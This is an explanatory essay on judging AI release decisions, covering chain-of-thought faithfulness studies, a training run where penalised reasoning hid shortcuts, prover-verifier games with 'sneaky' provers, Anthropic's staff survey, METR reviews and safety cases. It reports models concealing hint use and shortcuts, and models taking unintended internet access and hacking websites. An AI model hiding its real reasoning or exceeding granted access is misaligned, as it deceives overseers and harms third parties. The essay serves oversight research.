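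In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces in photographs. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at the time in only about 13% of those trials. Some who didn't notice praised features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The group later reversed some of people's answers to a questionnaire on moral issues, and 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own.

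These findings may also apply to decisions that people think hard about. The professional analysts in the coin-flip experiment described earlier were working on a policy recommendation, and the reasons they gave also left out what had influenced them.

An inaccurate reason can also become more accurate later. When Johansson and colleagues showed people the same pairs of faces again, the participants tended to choose the face they had been tricked into defending. This fits Peters's point that giving a reason changes what a person does next.

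### Demanding reasons from trained intuition

Demanding reasons can also do harm when good judgment comes from experience that nobody can put into words. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program that beat the best human Go players, searched through sequences of moves and used a neural network to rate the resulting positions. Anyone who knows the rules can follow a sequence of moves, but the network's ratings came from training on a huge number of positions. An engineer could pick out a few sequences that fit the network's rating and present them as the reasons for it. They might persuade a novice, who would still not know why the network rated the position highly.

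An experienced forecaster who feels uneasy about a release could be in the same position. If the board insists on an argument, she may invent one that has little to do with her unease. A colleague then refutes it, and the board dismisses a warning that was better than the reason she gave. She might also start making only forecasts she can defend, and become less accurate.

An experiment provides some evidence for this second harm. In 1991, Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. The average correlation with experts' ratings was 0.55 among students who gave no reasons for their ratings, but only 0.11 among those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Choosing jam is very different from assessing AI risk, but it is also a case where people know more than they can explain.

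It would be better to ask the forecaster what experience her unease comes from and how often similar feelings have turned out to be right. She can answer both questions honestly without inventing an argument. Her answers also help show when intuition deserves little weight. Nobody has seen hundreds of AI releases end in disaster, so she can't have learned from as many outcomes as a Go player, who learns from thousands of finished games. The board could still treat unexplained unease as a reason to run more tests, since a false alarm would then waste only some time.

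### What models write about their answers

Language models often write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether this text reveals what influenced the answer. They added hints to questions, such as worked examples in which the right answer was always "A". In 2025 researchers at Anthropic ran similar tests on reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that models in both studies frequently followed the hint without mentioning it.

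*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the relevant information in the question affects the answer through the written steps. If some of that information affects the answer directly, the reasoning is unfaithful, and a hint in the question can change the answer while the written steps stay nearly the same.

The usual score for faithfulness is

(cases where the model followed the hint and acknowledged its influence)/(cases where the model followed the hint).

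In the version of the test that *CRoS* (2026) describes, every hint suggests a wrong answer, and the researchers use only questions that the model gets right without a hint. They also avoid multiple choice. With four options, a model that abandoned the right answer at random would pick the hinted one a third of the time, and the score would wrongly include those picks as effects of the hint.

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 reasoning models followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the model's thinking but not in the answer it gave the user. In another 11.8%, they appeared in neither. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint about two-thirds of the time. The share of cases in which these words appeared only in the thinking ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models, so an overseer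 can't assume that one model's record applies to another.

These percentages are all approximate. Young counted keywords, but a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that two automatic methods of judging the same kind of test gave overall faithfulness rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. The gap was largest, at 43 percentage points, for hints that relied on the model's tendency to please.

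There is also a serious objection to the test. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. In some of its examples, the hint changed the written steps, and those steps led to the wrong answer. One model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear of obstacles. A reader could catch that mistake without knowing about the hint. But the reader couldn't predict that the model would answer correctly without the hint, and overseers need such predictions to decide how far to trust a model on new cases.

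Written reasoning is probably most faithful on hard problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites 2025 research that found it tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. On other problems, models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between faithful reasoning and correct answers, although models tended to be less certain of their answers when their reasoning was less faithful.

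### A penalty on the wrong text

Training can make written reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of getting a good grade without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and not part of any production model, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

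Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer during the run, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. Anyone monitoring the model by counting those words would have concluded that the penalty on the reasoning was working. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts at the start. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the grading process, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the change.

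A company could do the same thing to its safety team by criticising every memo in which someone admits a doubt. The memos would soon contain fewer doubts, whether or not the models had become safer.

### Training for answers that can be checked

Another approach is to train a model to write reasons that a reader can verify, and not to worry about whether they are the real ones. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with primary-school mathematics. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much weaker one, the verifier, scored how convincing they were. The training went in rounds:

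1. The team trained the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. It then trained the prover in two roles. The "helpful" prover earned rewards for right solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover earned them for wrong solutions that did.
3. The sneaky solutions went into the verifier's next round of training, so that the same tricks would stop working.

For comparison, the team trained another prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with little time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones. The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy to judge as the original model's, but its accuracy improved only about half as much. Kirchner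 and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the one trained only to be correct.

The method also worked badly when the verifier was extremely weak or as large as the prover, and it relied on problems with known answers, of which the board has almost none. The sneaky prover's errors became harder for people to spot too, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

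Kim and Lee made solutions checkable with almost no loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solved the problem, and the other translated the solution into a form that a verifier could check. Accuracy was 57.0% before translation and 56.9% after it, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained to do both jobs. They used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

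They call a translation faithful if it ends with the same answer as the original solution. This is much weaker than requiring it to report how the first model reached that answer, and the translator can argue for the answer in a completely different way. The translation may be excellent evidence for the answer, but it gives little help in predicting what the first model will do next.

### How much silence is worth

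People who care only about accuracy can fairly cite all this against treating an explanation as a safeguard. But a hidden influence that changes a model's answer can also change its stated probability. Even an imperfect explanation sometimes reveals that influence, which a probability alone can't do.

Suppose a model never mentions a shortcut it didn't take. At the start of Google's run, finding no mention of a shortcut was about nine times (1/0.112) as likely if the model had taken none as if it had taken one. By the end, this factor was less than three. In Young's cases, the same calculation for hints gives about eight for someone who could read the thinking and 1.5 for someone who saw only the answer. For a bare number the factor is one, because it comes with no text that could mention a shortcut. None of these reaches the roughly twenty that the board needs, but an overseer who knows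 the factor is better off with the text. An overseer who takes a fluent explanation as proof could do worse than one who has only a number and distrusts it.

If people need reasons to use a signal well, the evidence favours reasons they can check, because a sound argument remains sound even if it isn't the real reason for the signal. To learn when a signal will fail, the board should test the stated reason the way the hospital researchers did. It could use the two-group comparison of forecasters described earlier, changing only the factor the forecasters gave as their reason.

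People who think the public is owed reasons disagree about whether the stated reason must be the real one. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, don't require it to be, and neither do Babic and his co-authors. Nguyen and colleagues argue that even a rationale made up afterwards can help an auditor. When they trained three models on advice that broke social norms, the models began to justify their choices by self-interest, which gave auditors a clue to what was in the training data. That may be enough for a regulator who wants to know what shaped a system, but not for the patient with poor kidney function, who could spend months in treatment because of a reason that was correct but not the real one, and then be rejected again.

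## A staff survey and written safety cases in real release decisions

In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 after concluding that the model had not reached a threshold in the company's safety policy. A model would reach the threshold if it could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher who works for the company only remotely. Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model.

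Anthropic used a staff survey because Opus 4.6 had passed most of its automated tests, and such tests can rule out a capability only while models fail them. In one test, Opus 4.6 used experimental tools to make code run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up. On a set of research tasks, the model scored 0.612, where a score below 0.6 would have been strong evidence that it lacked the capability. It still failed a few tests, such as writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, but Anthropic no longer relied on any of the automated tests.

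### Sixteen answers

Anthropic asked the 16 staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better software and tools around it. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the three and the two, several of whom had given other answers that conflicted with this one, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, so its final count was zero out of 16.

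These conversations may well have cleared up real misunderstandings, but Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers suggested danger, so the count could only fall. If any of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out.

An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose employees would answer yes 60% of the time about a model that crosses the threshold and 20% of the time about one that doesn't, and that they answer independently. Five yeses and eleven noes are then

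(0.2/0.6)⁵ × (0.8/0.4)¹¹ ≈ 8.4

times as likely if the model falls short as if it crosses. For 16 noes the factor is 2¹⁶, or about 65,000. The board with the 2% forecast needs a factor of about twenty, so the original answers wouldn't be enough and the revised ones would be far more than enough. The true factor for 16 noes must be much smaller, because colleagues share information and mistakes. Nobody knows the 60% and 20% either, since Anthropic had never surveyed its staff about a model that did cross the threshold. It also hadn't decided in advance how many yeses would be too many.

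### What METR could see

The evaluator METR later examined this reasoning, which Anthropic had repeated in a company-wide risk report. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR was persuaded mostly by other evidence, including its own tests and the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. A board could commission similar tests before a release, but it couldn't yet have evidence from months of public use.

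The survey's most serious fault was in its answer options. The least worrying option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked that box, and the result would have looked unanimous. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

The survey's wording also favoured ruling the threshold out. Its introduction described it to employees as one of the main inputs to that decision, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this a minor issue.

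METR also doubted that employees can judge how AI affects their work, because of its earlier experiments with software developers. In a 2025 trial, experienced developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Those were different people, though, and they overestimated AI. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they would have been too quick to say that the model could replace a researcher, so the trial gives no particular reason to think they underestimated the model.

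Outsiders could have found some of these problems from the system card, which gave the number of participants, their first answers, the follow-ups and the fact that the question was about a probability above 50%. But METR knew the survey's title, opening line, table heading and exact options only because Anthropic shared the questions in confidence. Anthropic also told METR that one of the five employees it contacted again had never directly answered the question, but the risk report had stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) lists this as a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

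METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. Anthropic had the power to veto the review at the time, but it removed nothing.

One of METR's main objections concerned the argument around the survey, so anyone who read the published report could have made it. Anthropic had treated the model's inability to fully automate research as enough to keep the risk low. METR replied that progress might still speed up enormously if AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people only chose the direction.

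Outsiders could also run the survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a third party should ideally interview employees and managers and publish the results. Employees might find it easier to give inconvenient answers to someone outside the company.

### Judgments that are hard to explain

For a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people and didn't follow up with any of them. One respondent thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to with three months of improvements. By then, Anthropic had changed the threshold. A model now met it only if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

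Anthropic ruled this out mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and followed the progress of research. Anthropic called the decision informed but admitted that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible". The judgment was therefore a signal with almost no stated reasons, and nobody can yet measure how accurate the officer's judgments are, because no model is known to have crossed the threshold.

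To convey the intuition, Anthropic published examples of the model's failures. In one, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. The examples are informative, and outsiders can debate whether a junior researcher would do the same. But Anthropic chose them to illustrate a conclusion it had reached in another way, much as an engineer might pick a few sequences of moves to justify AlphaGo's rating of a position.

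Anthropic also compared how fast its models' overall test scores had risen before and after a chosen date. The later pace was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the date, a range that includes a doubling. The policy concerned only acceleration caused by AI, so Anthropic couldn't decide from the measurement alone. It argued that this acceleration had other causes.

Some later system cards mostly compare a new model with an older one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model doesn't surpass the company's most capable model. Anthropic similarly compared Claude Opus 5 with Claude Mythos 5, and added that Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its researchers. These comparisons save a lot of work, but any mistake in assessing the older model carries over to the assessment of the new one.

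In August 2026 Anthropic published another risk report, with a new test called CoBench. The blogger thezvi (2026) explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that models have to find the causes of real problems that the company had already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, and an internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Outsiders can hold the company to a stated figure like the 85% more easily than to an officer's impression. But the 85% is also a judgment, since nobody has tested a model that can replace the staff.

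Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic still didn't believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, but had become less sure over the same period because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

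### How to build a safety case

Other industries have long relied on safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the safety case to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers have since used safety cases for aircraft, cars, hospitals and tall buildings.

A safety case consists of claims that something is safe in a given use, evidence from tests or observations, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. The board's safety team might claim that its model won't help anyone shut down a power grid. Its evidence could be that ten specialists spent a month trying to get such help and failed. The argument would be that the specialists were at least as skilled as any likely attacker, and that a month was long enough.

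Writers can easily leave out the argument because the evidence seems sufficient on its own. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework that supports the claim "this AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack" directly with evidence, with no argument in between. The directors would probably accept that the ten specialists failed. They are more likely to disagree about whether real attackers would fail too, and they can't examine that step if nobody has written it down.

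### An aircraft that was safe on paper

In September 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written a safety case for the Nimrod in the preceding years. The Nimrod Review, an independent inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, reported in 2009 that the safety case had missed the danger of leaking fuel reaching a very hot pipe, which probably caused the fire.

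BAE handed over the work with about 40% of the hazards still open and about 30% unclassified. An independent adviser approved the project before reading any of BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that the people involved had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was already safe after 30 years of flying.

The disaster shows that a long safety case can exist without anyone having done the thinking it is supposed to record, and people usually cite it as an argument against trusting documents. But the assumption behind the safety case rested on a signal that came with no reasons: the fleet's long record, which seemed so reassuring that nobody looked hard for a reason to doubt it. The board could make the same mistake if it skimmed the forty pages because the company's earlier models had done no harm.

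Feakins and colleagues call this kind of document "paper safety". Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" to keep attention on the danger, but Feakins and colleagues say the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases.

### Safety cases for AI

Feakins and colleagues mainly complain that AI developers write safety cases too late. In aviation, engineers identify hazards at the design stage, record how each decision reduced them, and update the safety case until the aircraft retires. AI developers tend to write theirs around release, and mostly argue that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues compare this with calling an aircraft safe because it didn't crash in a test.

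Starting the safety case earlier would help, for example by recording why the company chose one training method over a more dangerous one. But the comparison with aviation is limited, because aircraft engineers know which design decisions make a wing stronger, while AI developers often can't predict how a training decision will affect a model's behaviour. Until they can, much of any AI safety case will have to rest on tests of the finished model.

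Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objects to safety cases for AI altogether. Feakins and colleagues report that he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people think worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. This could happen because a team told to write a case for safety will look for reasons to believe in it, and after months of work won't want to find a flaw. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk, so he is criticising bad ones.

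The reply is reasonable as a definition, but it doesn't include a way to stop a company from writing a bad safety case. The accountability experiments described earlier suggest it would help to ask the team to assess the risk without telling it which conclusion would be welcome, though in practice everyone would know which conclusion that was.

Despite these objections, companies are adopting safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety frameworks, as Feakins and colleagues note. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly commits the company to writing down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. For instance, if a justification assumes that nobody can remove a safeguard, staff know to reopen the decision when somebody does, which they couldn't know from a probability of 0.05%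 alone.

A critic can challenge individual premises of a written argument, as happened with Anthropic's August report. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims, including that serious harm would probably be caught and limited. The blogger thezvi objects that, by the company's own account, models had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a review of old records. This is good evidence against one of the premises, though it doesn't refute the overall conclusion, and a reader could find it without inside access. Thezvi had expected stronger arguments and came away slightly less confident that the risk was low.

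But written arguments can be as weak as a survey. In its March review of Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, METR (2026) accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. As with the survey, METR agreed partly because of evidence that didn't exist before the release.

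### Using a number and an argument together

The simplest way for the board to use both the 2% forecast and the forty-page safety case is to let the forecast determine how closely somebody examines the safety case. If the pool's estimate is above the board's threshold, or far above the safety team's own estimate, an outside team has to review the safety case before the directors vote. A mistaken forecast then wastes some of the reviewers' time, so the forecasts don't have to be nearly as accurate as they would if they settled the decision. The first answers to Anthropic's survey would have been a good trigger for further investigation, because five of the 16 employees had given a worrying answer.

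A board can also ask the safety team for a probability at each step of its argument. If the conclusion needs n steps, the chance that the whole argument holds is

P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step n, given all the earlier steps).

Five steps at 99% each give about 95%, so the argument has about a 5% chance of failing somewhere. That sounds hopeless beside a threshold of 0.1%, but a failed argument doesn't mean that the model will do harm. It only means that the directors are back to relying on whatever else they know. If they then rely on the pool's 2%, and if harm is impossible when every step holds, the overall risk is

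0.049 × 0.02 ≈ 0.1%,

which is just low enough.

This is legitimate only if the forecasters hadn't already taken the safety case into account. It also slightly understates the risk, because finding that a step is false would itself be evidence that the model is riskier. If the risk in that case were 4% instead of 2%, the total would be 0.2% and the answer would be no. Still, the calculation shows the directors what they are relying on, so they can ask whether anyone really believes the 99% figure.

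Steps that depend on each other need particular care. In its August report, Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and acknowledges that many of the later claims would fail if this one were false. Suppose someone thinks the first claim has a 5% chance of being false, and that serious harm would follow in 10% of those cases. The risk of serious harm is then at least 0.5%, five times the board's threshold, no matter how high a probability they give the later claims.

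The third way to combine the two is to have an outsider examine both. METR could identify the survey's flaws because it saw the questions and could ask Anthropic about them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader pilot that it ran in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks from AI agents inside those companies. According to thezvi, a METR staff member also tested Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those the company already knew about.

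An evaluator like this can check what a signal given without reasons is based on while still protecting secrets. The public then has to trust the evaluator, but people can at least judge an organisation that publishes its reasons and sometimes disagrees with the company. Much depends on who can stop the evaluator from publishing, and METR wanted future companies to be able to remove only sensitive details.

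### Pausing on a number alone

One compromise, mentioned earlier, is to let a bare signal justify a pause but never a release. Companies already do something similar when they are unsure. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic wrote its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 partly because it wasn't certain that the model fell short of the company's own threshold. Such a report was the main additional requirement for a model that crossed the threshold, so an error in the staff survey would have done less damage than it might seem.

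False alarms seem likely to cause few needless pauses. Suppose a company makes 20 releases a year, nearly all of them harmless, and the signal wrongly flags 5% of harmless models. The company then pauses needlessly about once a year. If one model in 50 is dangerous and the signal catches 80% of those, it raises about 1.3 alarms a year, and one in four is real. But if only one model in a thousand is dangerous, only about one alarm in 60 is real, and directors who have sat through dozens of false alarms may start to ignore the signal.

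Whether a pause is worthwhile also depends on what people do with the time. Let p be the risk of harm, C its cost, D the cost of the pause, and s the chance that the pause leads someone to find and remove the danger. The pause is worth it if

s × p × C > D.

At a 2% risk of a harm 1,000 times as large as the benefit of release, a pause that loses a twentieth of that benefit is worthwhile if s is above 0.25%, which is a very low threshold. However, s will be lower after a bare number than after a specific warning, because the safety team won't know where to look. It will also fall with each further pause, as the team runs out of obvious things to check. The board should therefore use the pause to ask the forecasters what worries them.

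Deciding how to end the pause is harder. If the team finds no flaws and the pool's forecast is still 2%, the directors face the same decision as before. They can release the model only if they think the argument, including the failed search for flaws, is strong enough to outweigh the forecast. A rule about pauses can give them more time to make that judgment, but they still have to make it.

The strongest objection is that delay also does harm. A new model might help doctors diagnose illnesses or help companies fix flaws in their software before criminals find them. If a model would save 1,200 lives in its first year, pausing its release for a month would lead to about 100 deaths. Customers might also switch to a competitor's less careful model. These harms belong in D, and a company that leaves them out will pause too often. But a company that wants to release will probably exaggerate them,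 so the board should ask for the same quality of evidence about the benefits as about the risks.

A model can still be dangerous if it isn't released. Anthropic is keeping Model 2 for internal use, but two of the main dangers in its risk reports, sabotage and runaway automation of research, can arise inside the company. If a board pauses the public release while thousands of copies keep working internally, it prevents only some of the risk. And if the release is an update that fixes a dangerous flaw, a pause leaves the flawed version in use.

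A better rule would therefore depend on which choice the board can reverse. The board can usually end a delay within a day. It can also withdraw a model that runs on the company's own computers, though it can't undo what the model has already done. But if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy, it can never get them back. An unexplained 2% is a much better reason to delay publishing weights than to delay a trial with a hundred customers, which the company could stop the same afternoon.
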